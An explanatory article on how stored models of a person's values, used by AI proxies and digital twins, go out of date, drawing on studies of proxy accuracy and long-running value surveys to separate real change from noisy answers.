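# Keeping a model of someone's values current as the person changes their mind

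## What a value model is and how it goes out of date

A value model is a stored representation of what one person cares about that a computer uses to predict that person's answers or choices. It can be as small as three numbers or as large as the transcript of a two-hour interview. When someone uses it to answer, advise or decide in the person's place, it acts as a proxy. Values are general priorities, such as family, money or a clean environment. They influence many preferences, which are rankings of particular options, such as one job over another.

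A developer builds the model at one time, but the person can change afterwards. She may marry, fall ill, or stop caring so much about promotion. A real change in what a person values is called drift, and a model that was right when built but no longer fits the person is stale. Drift is hard to notice because people's answers also vary from one week to the next when their values haven't changed, and this variation is called noise.

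Proxies are already in use. Market researchers question simulated respondents instead of people. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built such respondents from a German household panel because many firms hold similar records on their customers. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) was written with future software assistants in mind, which will have to decide which of a user's data to share. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), Jeremy Allaire, who runs the stablecoin company Circle, gave an AI agent his podcast interviews, public writing and internal messages, then made it available to more than 1,000 employees who might otherwise have waited for a meeting with him. Medical ethicists have proposed predicting which treatment a patient would choose once the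 patient can no longer say.

### Four ways to store what someone values

The simplest value model is a set of weights. Suppose a planning assistant has followed the choices of a woman named Ana and worked out how much three things count for her: career 0.5, family 0.2, the environment 0.3. She has two job offers. Job A scores 9 on career, 3 on family and 5 on the environment; job B scores 5, 8 and 5. The assistant multiplies each score by its weight and adds up:

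- Job A: 0.5 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.6
- Job B: 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.6

It recommends A. A program finds the weights by searching for the numbers that best reproduce choices Ana has already made. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that simple linear rules, applied consistently, tend to beat holistic judgement even when the weights are a bit off. Anyone can read the three weights and change one of them. The rule cannot account for anything it has no column for, such as Ana's commute.

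A written profile is more flexible. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, takes a description of the person in its prompt (the text it receives before it answers) and responds as that person would. Fawaz and colleagues' system turns someone's past answers into a short portrait in plain English, tests the portrait against decisions the person made, and rewrites it until its predictions match them. On one set of data-sharing decisions, the system's accuracy reached 87%, and the portraits took up 80 to 95% less room in the prompt than the raw answers. Ana could read her portrait and cross out a sentence. Other developers skip the summary and put a whole interview in the prompt.

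Fine-tuning trains the language model further on a person's records, which puts the record into the network's own parameters. The results so far give little reason to expect that a model that sounds like Ana will also judge like her. In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) made "digital twins" (language-model copies of real individuals) of 710 people who had taken part in recorded video calls with strangers. They let the twins meet in simulated first conversations and compared how much the twins liked each other with how much the real people had. Twins with only a written profile produced ratings that correlated 0.28 with the real ones. In an exploratory second round, further training on the participants' own speech lowered the correlation to 0.13, and in about 70% of calls a speaker repeated whole sentences word for word. Another drawback of fine-tuning,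 which matters for everything that follows, is that nobody can open the parameters and find the part about Ana's career.

The remaining form is a memory that grows with use. *AI YOU Town* (2026) describes a personal twin as a loop in which each interaction yields new evidence, the evidence updates the profile, and the profile shapes the next interaction. This keeps adding to the profile, but a new entry does not by itself remove an old one. Because the interactions in this loop are simulated, the profile can also end up based on its own output instead of on the person. A record of what someone really does avoids that problem, and in earlier work a model given a log of a person's everyday computer use predicted their later behaviour well.

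### How well the models fit at the start

To judge how far a model has gone out of date, we need to know how well it fitted when new. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) at Stanford University ran a large test of this with 1,052 US adults, reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours, following a script that researchers outside the team had written for another project. The questions ranged from the person's life story to their views on race. The participants then completed a personality inventory and the core of the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on attitudes and circumstances. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

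A language model (Claude Opus 5.5) answered survey questions in each participant's place, using different kinds of information about them, with the question at issue removed from its input. Given only demographic details such as age, gender, race and politics, it matched the person's exact answer 60.4% of the time. Always picking the most common answer in the sample would have scored 59.3%, so the demographic details added almost nothing. The model scored 69.4% with the interview alone, 69.3% with other survey answers alone, and 72.8% with both. Participants repeated their earlier answers 79.5% of the time. This retest agreement is the right benchmark, since it would be odd to fault a model for missing answers that the person would not give twice.

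Removing a random 80% of the interview transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. On the economic games, the interview and survey did not improve the model's predictions. Its average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.29 with the interview and survey and 0.27 with demographics, while guessing the sample average gave an error of 0.28. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

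Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a team based mainly at Columbia University, got a much less encouraging result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They worked with 1,784 people who had each answered more than 500 questions for an earlier project. They made a digital twin of each person by putting that person's full set of answers into the prompt of GPT-4.1, then gave the people and their twins the same 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes.

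| What the model had to go on | Park and colleagues: exact matches | Peng and colleagues: closeness (0 to 1) | Peng and colleagues: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 59.3% (most common answer) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full record | 72.8% | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | – | – |

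In the Columbia study, 500 answers improved accuracy over demographics by 0.002, which is not statistically significant. The answers did help predict who would score higher than whom, but the correlation was weak, at 0.20. The digital twins also misrepresented people in systematic ways. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news release on the study, gives the example of a twin that answers as an average woman rather than as one individual woman. The twins were too similar to one another, too rational and too optimistic about people and technology, and they matched well-off and well-educated people better than others.

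Part of the gap between the two studies comes from how they score answers. The Stanford team counted exact matches, while the Columbia measure gives partial credit for near misses. A twin that answers 6 where the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833, but random answers already score 0.629, which leaves little room for improvement to show. Stanford's headline correlations for personality are also calculated across one person's traits, while Columbia's are calculated across people on one question. Stanford's method makes a high correlation easier to get, because nearly everyone rates honesty above fame, and a model that has learned only this will correlate well with almost anybody. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, computed both kinds of correlation on the same twins and found that the within-person figure was consistently higher.

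Arithmetic can't fully explain the difference, though. On survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.64, using a method that estimates the underlying agreement when answer categories are coarse. Kinzinger and Hartmann measured correlation the way the Columbia study did and got up to 0.59 on 183 questions held back from the German panel. The Columbia study differs in how far its questions were from the material in the prompt. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion and family, and the interview also touched on these subjects. It contained the answer to about one survey item in ten and gave grounds for inferring about four in ten more. The Columbia participants had mostly completed personality and reasoning tests, and then answered questions in the new studies about hiring algorithms or sharing misinformation.

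A check in each study supports this reading. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning program on the full records plus as many as 650 other people's answers to the question being predicted, but its correlation stayed below 0.29. The records held little information about those outcomes. The same sort of program, given the Stanford survey answers and demographics, reached 72.6%, about as good as the language model. Better language models help somewhat, since the older GPT-4o reached roughly 68% on the Stanford survey with the same combined record, but using newer models in the Columbia design barely changed its results.

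A value model predicts well on questions similar to the ones it was built from, but poorly on very different ones. An assistant that has followed Ana's career decisions can predict her next one with fair confidence, but it should be much less confident about how she would vote on a wind farm.

### Three errors that look alike

Suppose the assistant recommends job A and Ana wants job B. Three different faults can cause this wrong prediction. They look the same from outside but need different repairs.

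The value model may have been wrong from the start. Perhaps Ana's career weight was 0.3 all along, and the assistant put down 0.5 because that is typical of people with her education. Language models are prone to this error. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, matched 14,000 simulated respondents one to one with real participants in a European survey. One language model's answers correlated 0.59 with the typical answer for a person's profile, but only 0.28 with the actual person's answer. For a second model, the figures were 0.55 and 0.26. Real people's answers correlated only 0.44 with the typical answer for their own profile, so both models followed the profile more closely than real people did. Asking a model the same question repeatedly did not recover the individual's differences from the typical answer.

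A value model can be wrong from the start, and holding it steady will not correct it. Researchers have put a lot of work into preventing "persona drift", in which a language model departs from its assigned profile during a long conversation. The term does not refer to any change in the person. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) warns that "stability is not validity", because the same techniques will also preserve a profile that was inaccurate to begin with.

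The model may instead have been fitted to noise. Ana filled in the questionnaire the day after a good performance review, and her answers favoured career more than they would have a week later. The Stanford data give an idea of the size of this error. When Park and colleagues scored their best simulations against the answers participants gave two weeks later, instead of those from the first sitting, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7%. Simulations with only the survey answers lost 1.6 points, those with only the interview 0.9, and those with only demographics 0.1. The models given more of the person's own words and answers from the first round lost more, as one would expect if they had picked up passing moods and slips along with the values. Real change is an unlikely explanation, because two weeks is short and participants' answers were steadier over that time than the survey's long-run reliability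 estimates on 108 of 131 questions. The way to reduce this error is to collect more answers on more than one occasion, and the basic method is to ask the same question twice.

Only the remaining fault is true staleness, where the model was right until Ana changed her mind. There is less evidence about this fault, because most studies build and test their models within weeks. Fawaz and colleagues found that profiles made from one privacy survey could reproduce the results of a separate survey when the two were a few years apart, but did worse when the gap was nearly a decade. That result covers whole populations and reflects new technology as well as new attitudes, so it doesn't show how quickly any one person's profile goes out of date.

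A value model needs new evidence from the person to stay current, and adding today's date to the prompt is not a substitute. Zhang and Ma tested a similar approach with a panel that answered questions in repeated waves during the COVID-19 pandemic. They varied the date in the prompt and added information about the state of the pandemic and current events. The models mostly recognised the dates and events, but accuracy moved by half a percentage point or less for three of the four models, and the fourth got worse when the date or the events were false.

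A single test years later cannot show whether a model's errors come from misjudging the person, noisy answers or a change of mind. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built profiles of Dutch panel members from their answers before 2023 and tested them on the same people's later answers. On the panel's regular questionnaires, the best version matched 53.6% of answers, compared with 47.8% for a model with no personal information. The other 46% may be any mix of the three causes. Separating them requires a score from when the model is built, another from shortly afterwards and a third from much later. The Stanford study has the first two, and surveying its participants again some years later would supply the third.

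### When a stale weight changes the choice

Ana's model was right when the assistant built it. Four years later, she weighs career at 0.2, family at 0.5 and the environment still at 0.3. If she were offered the same two jobs now, she would score A at 4.8 and B at 6.5 and take B. The assistant still uses the old weights, so it recommends A.

At what point did it start to be wrong? Hold the environment at 0.3 and call the career weight *w*, so that family gets whatever is left, 0.7 − *w*. Then:

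- Job A: 9*w* + 3(0.7 − *w*) + 1.5 = 3.6 + 6*w*
- Job B: 5*w* + 8(0.7 − *w*) + 1.5 = 7.1 − 3*w*

Job A wins as long as 9*w* is greater than 3.5, that is, as long as the career weight stays above about 0.39. This is the decision boundary. If Ana's career weight fell evenly over the four years, the scores by her true weights would have run like this:

| Years since the model was built | Ana's career weight | Job A | Job B | Her choice |
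|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 6.60 | 5.60 | A |
| 1 | 0.425 | 6.15 | 5.83 | A |
| 2 | 0.350 | 5.70 | 6.05 | B |
| 3 | 0.275 | 5.25 | 6.28 | B |
| 4 | 0.200 | 4.80 | 6.50 | B |

She crosses the boundary after about eighteen months. Until then the model is stale, but its advice is still correct. Just past the boundary the advice is wrong, but she loses almost nothing by following it because the two jobs are almost equally good by her own values. The loss then grows by 0.09 points for each further 0.01 drop in the career weight, and reaches 1.7 by the fourth year.

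The boundary depends on the two jobs as much as on Ana. If job B had scored 4 on family instead of 8, the boundary would be at a career weight of 0.14, and A would have remained the better choice throughout the four-year shift. The same drift can therefore be harmless in one decision and lead the assistant to the wrong choice in another. Someone who judged the assistant only by whether Ana agreed with its choice between the original two jobs would have noticed nothing for the first year and a half, while her career weight fell by more than a fifth.

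## How long people's values last, according to long-running surveys

Ana's career and family weights swapped within four years. Researchers study how common such changes are by running panel surveys, in which they ask the same people the same questions over many years. Several panel studies of values use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which sorts values into ten types by the goal behind them. Benevolence is care for the people one is close to, and universalism is concern for everyone else and for nature. Self-direction means thinking and choosing for oneself, stimulation means excitement, and hedonism means pleasure. The other five are achievement, power (which includes wealth and social standing), security, conformity and tradition.

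Schwartz arranged the types in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Self-direction and stimulation (openness to change) lie across from security, conformity and tradition (conservation). Achievement and power (self-enhancement) lie across from benevolence and universalism (self-transcendence). A person who comes to care more about one group tends to care less about the opposite group.

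### What "stable" can mean

A group's values can be stable by one measure and change by another. Mean-level change is a shift in the group's average. Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's scores at two times, which shows, for example, whether people who cared more than others about security still do. Change within one person is the difference between that person's values at two times.

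Suppose everyone in a panel had moved 0.3 of their weight from career to family, as Ana did. The averages would have changed a lot, but the rank-order correlation would be 1, because people would still be in the same order on each value. Yet an assistant still using Ana's old weights would recommend the wrong job. If half the panel had moved towards family and the other half equally far towards career, the average would not have changed. A proxy needs to track change within the person. The ranking of her values against each other matters most, because choosing between two jobs means trading one value off against another.

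*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) measured all three kinds of stability in 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, who answered seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. Participants rated how important they found things such as "an exciting life" or "national security". The researchers used these ratings to build scores for nine of Schwartz's types, leaving out tradition, and adjusted each score for how highly the person rated everything else.

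To measure change within a person, researchers ranked each participant's nine values in 2008 and again in 2020, then correlated the two rankings. The median correlation was 0.70. A quarter of participants had a correlation below 0.47, and at least one person's ranking had almost completely reversed. Noisy answers lower these correlations, while priorities that most people share, such as benevolence over power, raise them. Shared priorities also raised the within-person correlations of digital twins.

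Rank-order stability, which measures how consistently people keep their positions relative to one another, averaged 0.53 between the first two surveys, a year apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years. Average scores changed mainly in the youngest generation, born between 1980 and 1992. This generation started 0.98 points above the oldest on stimulation, and the researchers estimated that about two-thirds of that gap closed in twelve years.

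### Separating drift from noise

A correlation of 0.44 after twelve years probably overstates how much people's values changed. The correlation had already fallen to 0.53 after one year, and it is hard to believe that values changed more in that year than in the next eleven, so most of the early drop must be noise.

A standard correction separates the two. Call the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people the reliability. If noise is random, it shrinks every correlation between two surveys by that same factor. Now suppose people's true scores correlate by some amount *s* from one year to the next, and that this loss compounds like interest. Then:

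observed correlation after *t* years = reliability × *s*^*t*

The first and last Dutch figures are enough to solve for both unknowns:

- After one year: 0.532 = reliability × *s*
- After twelve years: 0.441 = reliability × *s*^12
- Dividing the second by the first: *s*^11 = 0.829, so *s* = 0.983
- Reliability = 0.532 ÷ 0.983 = 0.54
- True stability over twelve years = 0.983^12 = 0.81

So the Dutch participants' values were much steadier than their answers. If scores follow a bell curve, a true correlation of 0.81 means that two people picked at random would still rank in the same order twelve years later about 80% of the time. With the raw correlation of 0.44, the figure would be about 65%. At this rate, the true correlation would take about 40 years to fall to 0.5, though the survey covers a much shorter period.

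The calculation did not use the surveys in between, so they can be used to check the formula. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.523 over two years and 0.514 over three. Leijen and colleagues observed slightly higher correlations of 0.529 and 0.541 over the two-year gaps, and 0.525 over both three-year gaps.

By the same numbers, a year's drift is small compared with the noise. The typical person's position relative to others moves by about 0.18 standard deviations of people's true scores in one year, 0.32 in three and 0.61 in twelve, while the noise in a single score is about 0.92. If someone repeats a short values questionnaire every year, most of the difference between one score and the next will be noise rather than a change of mind.

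The correction depends on several assumptions:

- **Reliability stays the same.** If people answer more carefully as they get used to the survey, the later correlations will be too high and will hide some of the drift. The second one-year gap, from 2013 to 2014, gave 0.549 instead of 0.532. Averaging the two one-year figures lowers the twelve-year result only slightly, to 0.80.
- **Errors are independent from one survey to the next.** A participant who always misreads the same question makes the same error every time. The formula counts that as a stable value and overstates stability.
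- **Everyone drifts at the same rate.** If young people change faster than old people, 0.81 is too high for the young and too low for the old.
- **The people who stayed resemble those who left.** Only 24% of the original respondents completed all seven surveys. Those who dropped out may have had more upheaval in their lives.

Another way to estimate reliability is to see how well the questions within one scale agree in a single sitting. By that method, the seven Dutch scales with more than one question have an average reliability of about 0.69. Dividing by 0.69 instead of 0.54 gives a stability of 0.77 after one year and 0.64 after twelve. These figures are lower because a mood affects all the answers someone gives in one sitting, so this method includes the mood in the person's true score and counts its passing as a change. For a proxy, a passing mood is noise, so the other method's twelve-year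 estimate of 0.8 is more useful.

### Which values last best

The correction also changes which values look stable. The table uses Leijen and colleagues' correlations for each value. Dividing the twelve-year correlation by the one-year correlation cancels out reliability and leaves an estimate of true stability over the other eleven years.

| Value | One year apart (average of two gaps) | Twelve years apart | Twelve-year figure ÷ one-year figure |
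|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Hedonism | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Conformity | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Achievement | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Universalism | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Power | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Stimulation | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Security | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Benevolence | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

In the raw figures, power and achievement are the least stable values. Much of that instability is measurement noise. The survey measured power, for example, with a single question about social recognition. After correcting for the noise, achievement is more stable than benevolence and security, reversing their order in the raw figures. The differences are small enough that chance could explain the exact order. Still, the three values whose averages did not change in any generation (hedonism, conformity and achievement) all rank in the top half for stability.

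How long a value lasts seems to depend more on how strongly the person holds it than on which value it is. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,875 Australian adults in 2017 and again in 2019. Participants saw 21 sets of five values and picked the most and least important in each set, which forced them to choose between values they might otherwise have rated equally. Among people who ranked wealth high (the 80th percentile of importance), the correlation between the two surveys was 0.92, compared with 0.25 among those who ranked it low (the 20th percentile). Across 20 narrowly defined values, the correlation averaged 0.55 overall and 0.77 at the 80th percentile. Personality traits did not follow this pattern.

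One explanation is that people act on their strongest values more often, and acting on a value strengthens it. Another is that people answer more carefully about things they care about. Lake and colleagues reply that their method should produce the most error for values of middling importance, whereas stability rose steadily with importance. That is a fair point, but they have only two surveys, which is too few to separate reliability from stability as the Dutch data allow, so some of the difference may come from steadier answers instead of steadier values.

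Benevolence and security were exceptions. Benevolence, which means caring for people close to one, had a correlation of 0.50 at both the 20th and the 80th percentile. The sample rated these two values the most important overall, and Lake and colleagues suggest that people follow them partly because society expects it, however much they personally care. The same two values are at the bottom of the table in the Dutch figures. A high weight on family in Ana's model is therefore less of a guarantee that the value will last than a high weight on tradition or wildlife, for example.

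A broad category can also hide large differences in stability. The four Australian measures of universalism, a single Schwartz value type, had two-year correlations of 0.75 for concern about animals, 0.67 for nature, 0.58 for equality and justice, and 0.52 for tolerance. Similarly, *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports from a study of 80,814 people that narrow values reveal more about someone's stage of life than broad ones do. A model that stores "the environment" as one number may be averaging a steady value with a changing one.

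### Age and the impressionable years

Many researchers believe that people form their outlook when young and then keep it. In 1989, the psychologist Jon Krosnick and the sociologist Duane Alwin distinguished two versions of this idea. Under the "impressionable years" hypothesis, people are very open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, but their openness then drops steeply and stays low. Under the "increasing persistence" hypothesis, resistance to change grows gradually throughout life. They tested both hypotheses on American election panel surveys conducted between 1956 and 1980 and found reasonable support for the impressionable years, according to *How are an individual's political values formed?* (2026).

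*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) found that values in the German general population changed most between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties and levelled off in the forties. This finding drew on a representative survey in which 7,833 people born between 1966 and 1978 answered questions about their values in up to eight years between 1990 and 2016. The paper also studied a smaller German panel of 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers, followed from 1999, when they were about 28, until 2017.

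The larger panel included questions close to Ana's dilemma. It measured conservation by how important people found a happy partnership and having children, and self-enhancement by how important they found career success and being able to afford things. In 1990, people without a degree rated career and money at 3.21 out of 4 on average, just above partnership and children at 3.11. By 2016, career and money had fallen to 2.86, and partnership and children had risen to 3.47. The group's average priorities had switched in the same way as Ana's, but over 26 years instead of four. Most participants answered in only one part of that period, so the averages come partly from different people.

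People's positions relative to one another also became more stable with age. For partnership and children, the correlation was 0.46 over two years at about age 21 and 0.72 over four years at about age 42. The Dutch study found a similar pattern in how people ranked their own values. Over twelve years, these rankings correlated 0.48 on average in the youngest generation and 0.64 among baby boomers. Young people may give noisier answers, which would exaggerate the difference, and the youngest Dutch group had only 106 members. Stability was slightly lower in the oldest generation than among baby boomers, but not significantly so.

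Smallenbroek and colleagues conclude that adults' values are not stable, partly because more than 40% of the variation among the activists, and about half in the general population, was within individuals rather than between them. But variation within individuals includes noise, and steady individual trends explained only 3 to 6% of the variation among the activists and about 5% in the general population (10% for partnership and children). The activists' results agree well with the Dutch estimate that just under half of the variation in a single score is noise.

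It is less clear whether people's values change because they age or because each generation starts out different. Leijen and colleagues attribute most age differences in adulthood to generation. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, by Smallenbroek and Stanciu, used data from 10,860 people in the same Dutch panel and found few differences between generations. The cause matters when modelling a young person's values, because they are likely to move towards those of today's older people if ageing is the cause but may never do so if generation is.

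### Do adults settle or keep updating?

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no firm views on policy questions and put together an answer when asked. If he was right, much of the change in people's answers between interviews is random. Other researchers think people keep revising their views throughout their lives as they encounter new people and information. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) devised a way to test these ideas against each other, using data from people who had answered the same question three times.

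Suppose a man answers no in the first survey and yes in the second. If he has changed his mind, he will probably answer yes in the third. If he has a settled leaning and sometimes strays from it, one of his two answers was a stray, and the third is as likely to be no as yes. So under active updating, the second answer predicts the third better than the first does. Under settled dispositions, the first two answers predict it equally well. Kiley and Vaisey express this as:

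predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant, and β shows how consistent people's answers are overall. Estimating φ answers the question. It is 0.5 if both earlier answers are equally informative, and it rises towards 1 if only the more recent of the two counts.

Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, asked three times at two-year intervals between 2006 and 2014. For most questions, φ lay between 0.5 and 0.6, and 40% of questions showed no evidence of updating. When 2,259 people were asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If none of these changes were real, about half, or 129 people, should have kept their new answer in the third survey, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people, under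 1% of the sample, as having really changed their minds, which is probably too low. If everyone who really changed their mind kept the new answer, and half of the others kept theirs by chance, then 37 people, or 1.6%, really changed their minds. By either estimate, the vast majority of the new answers were not real changes.

A follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), compared how well each theory fitted all three answers, rather than only how well it predicted the last. Each question was analysed separately in each panel, which gave 536 cases. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of them and updating in 16%, with the rest unclear. Updating fitted better in every panel for only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars. A person with a settled disposition may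 still give different answers at different times, but tends to return to their usual one.

Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, replied that these panels were too short. He used six longer panels from five countries, with 428 measures of attitudes, values and habits, and fitted a model in which each person has their own starting point and changes in a straight line. This model fitted best for 297 of the measures, and a model of settled dispositions fitted best for 112. Lasting change was common but small compared with the differences between people.

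The Dutch figures show how both sides can be right. If a survey asked about a value with a reliability of 0.54 and a yearly stability of 0.983 three times at two-year intervals, Kiley and Vaisey's φ would be about 0.53. With some 2,000 people, that is too close to 0.5 to distinguish from no updating, but the same slow drift reduces the true correlation to 0.81 after twelve years. A four-year panel is good at detecting sudden, lasting changes of mind, but it can easily miss gradual ones.

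In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue that researchers should ask how much people change instead of whether they do. After excluding noise, they divided the remaining variation into lasting differences between people and change within them. Across 609 questions from seven panels, change made up a median of 9.4% of that variation, and never more than 26%.

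That percentage can understate change for someone keeping a value model. Edelmann and colleagues measure each person's movement from the middle of the period, while a model built at the start must account for the whole distance to the end. Suppose someone moves steadily from 4 to 6 on a scale. Her average squared distance from her midpoint of 5 is about 0.33, but her squared distance from start to finish is 4, twelve times as much.

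### Political and moral views

These studies agree more on which views change than on how much. Edelmann and colleagues found very little lasting change in religious identity, views on the roles of men and women, and support for civil liberties. Change was greatest for life satisfaction, personal finances and confidence in particular leaders or parties. In Kiley and Vaisey's analysis, confidence in the executive branch of the US government had the highest φ, mainly because of the 2008 to 2012 panel, during which Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush. People were judging a different president, so their answers could have changed without any change in their values.

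The clearest evidence that people changed their minds was on gay rights, where all six questions showed updating at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions. Support for legalising marijuana was also shifting nationally, but Kiley and Vaisey found only weak signs that individuals changed their minds, which suggests that the shift came from younger generations replacing older ones. Changes of party were more likely to last than changes in how liberal or conservative people said they were. Personal milestones seem to have little effect on political views. *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) found no substantial effect of marriage, parenthood, divorce, a first job, unemployment or retirement on 40 measures of those views.

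Age had less effect on these attitudes than the impressionable-years hypothesis predicts. Of the 108 questions that showed any updating, 14 showed more among younger people, 8 showed more among older people, and 86 had no consistent age pattern. But updating on political ideology and on whether most people can be trusted disappeared after age 30. Edelmann and colleagues also found that on more than 80% of the American questions, change played a smaller part among college graduates than among people without a degree.

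### What to check often and what seldom

Opinions about things that change need the most frequent checks. A model that records "thinks the city spends too little on buses" can become wrong because Ana changes her mind or because the city buys more buses. It should store the circumstances along with the opinion and ask her again when they change. It can wait longer before asking again about the underlying priority, such as cheap transport for everyone. It should also check early on her views about any issue that is shifting in public debate, as gay rights was around 2010.

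A person's age should also affect how often an assistant checks whether her values have changed. The German results support checking the balance between career and family more often for someone in her twenties or early thirties than for someone of 50. They also suggest checking first for a shift towards family, since that is how the average person changed. But the average only justifies asking Ana about her priorities. If the assistant gave her career less weight just because she turned 30, it would be replacing her values with other people's.

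Religious identity, views on gender roles and civil liberties, and most values the person ranks unusually high can go years between checks. Care for close family and friends, and the wish for security, need checking more often than their high rank suggests. Weakly held values are the least predictable, but their small weight means they rarely change a decision. They are worth checking when two options are almost equal, as Ana's jobs were.

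For most of these priorities, repeating one question every year is a poor use of the person's time, because a year's drift is about a fifth of the noise in a single score. Asking several questions on different days every few years would reveal more. If the errors are independent, averaging four scores halves the noise to 0.46, while three years of drift adds up to 0.32. The typical change is still smaller than the remaining noise, so the model needs a rule for deciding whether a different answer is a change of mind.

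## Telling a change of mind from a wavering answer

When the assistant first modeled Ana's values, she rated the importance of her career at 6 out of 7. Two years later it asks again, and she says 4. The assistant can lower the weight it gives her career, or it can attribute the answer to a bad week at work and leave the model as it is. If it ignores a real change, it will keep recommending jobs she no longer wants, but updating on a passing mood would make an accurate model less accurate.

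The correction for noise in the Dutch panel estimates how far a whole group's views have drifted, so it can't show which members changed their minds. A contradiction between one person's answers is also weak evidence of a change of mind, since people in the Stanford study answered about one question in five differently after only two weeks.

### How far a rating has to move

Clinical psychologists face a similar problem when they want to know whether a patient who scores better after therapy has really improved. In *Clinical Significance*, Jacobson and Truax (1991) describe a test for this, the reliable change index, which compares the change in one person's score with the change that noise alone would produce. Calculating it requires the standard deviation of people's answers to the question and the correlation between their answers when they repeat it after a short time.

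Suppose ratings of career have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and a retest correlation of 0.76. Then:

- Noise in one rating: 1.2 × √(1 − 0.76) = 0.59
- Noise in the difference between two ratings: 0.59 × √2 = 0.83
- Movement that noise alone exceeds only 5% of the time: 1.96 × 0.83 = 1.63

Ana's rating fell by 2 points, more than the threshold of 1.63, so the test counts it as a change. A fall of 1 point would not have counted. The threshold depends heavily on how noisy the question is. With the reliability of 0.54 estimated for the Dutch survey, it would be 2.3 points, and Ana's rating would have to move by 3. The basic test also does not account for how extreme the first answer was. If the average person rates career at 4.5, someone who says 6 will on average say about 5.6 the next time, even if their values have not changed. *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, a later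 review, notes that several versions of the calculation exist and asks anyone who uses one to describe it in full.

The apparent amount of change also depends on the threshold. In *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), people rated six preferences before a planned event and again two weeks later. Two to five of the six ratings moved by at least two points after 45.7% of events, but by at least three points after only 17.5%.

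An assistant that applies the test to ten values at once has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. It will also miss most slow change. A typical twelve-year drift in the Dutch panel would come to about 0.6 points on this scale, far below the threshold of 1.63. A change too small to pass the test may therefore be real. Averaging four answers on each occasion would lower the threshold to about 0.8, which is still too high to catch drift of that size.

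### Asking the same moral question again and again

Ana's weights come from her choices, which can't change by degrees, since she either picks the same job again or she doesn't. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied how often people reverse their choices. They recruited 1,410 people and asked them which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight listed features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Participants could take part in up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, about two days apart on average. The results come from the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

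Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients' sides so that participants would not recognise the repeats. In two of the six, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. The remaining four were more evenly balanced. Participants changed their answers to the same comparison 6 to 20% of the time on average, and they were less consistent on the more balanced ones.

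The study extends a smaller one, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which analysed the choices of 19 people and then another 52, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The 52 gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three comparisons where nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88% of the time on three that divided people. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six comparisons.

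Carelessness explains little of this wavering. Participants were asked to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. For one of the comparisons, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 seconds on their usual one. The best predictor of wavering was how close the two patients' scores were under the participant's own weights. Keswani and colleagues found the same, and also found that people who considered more features wavered more.

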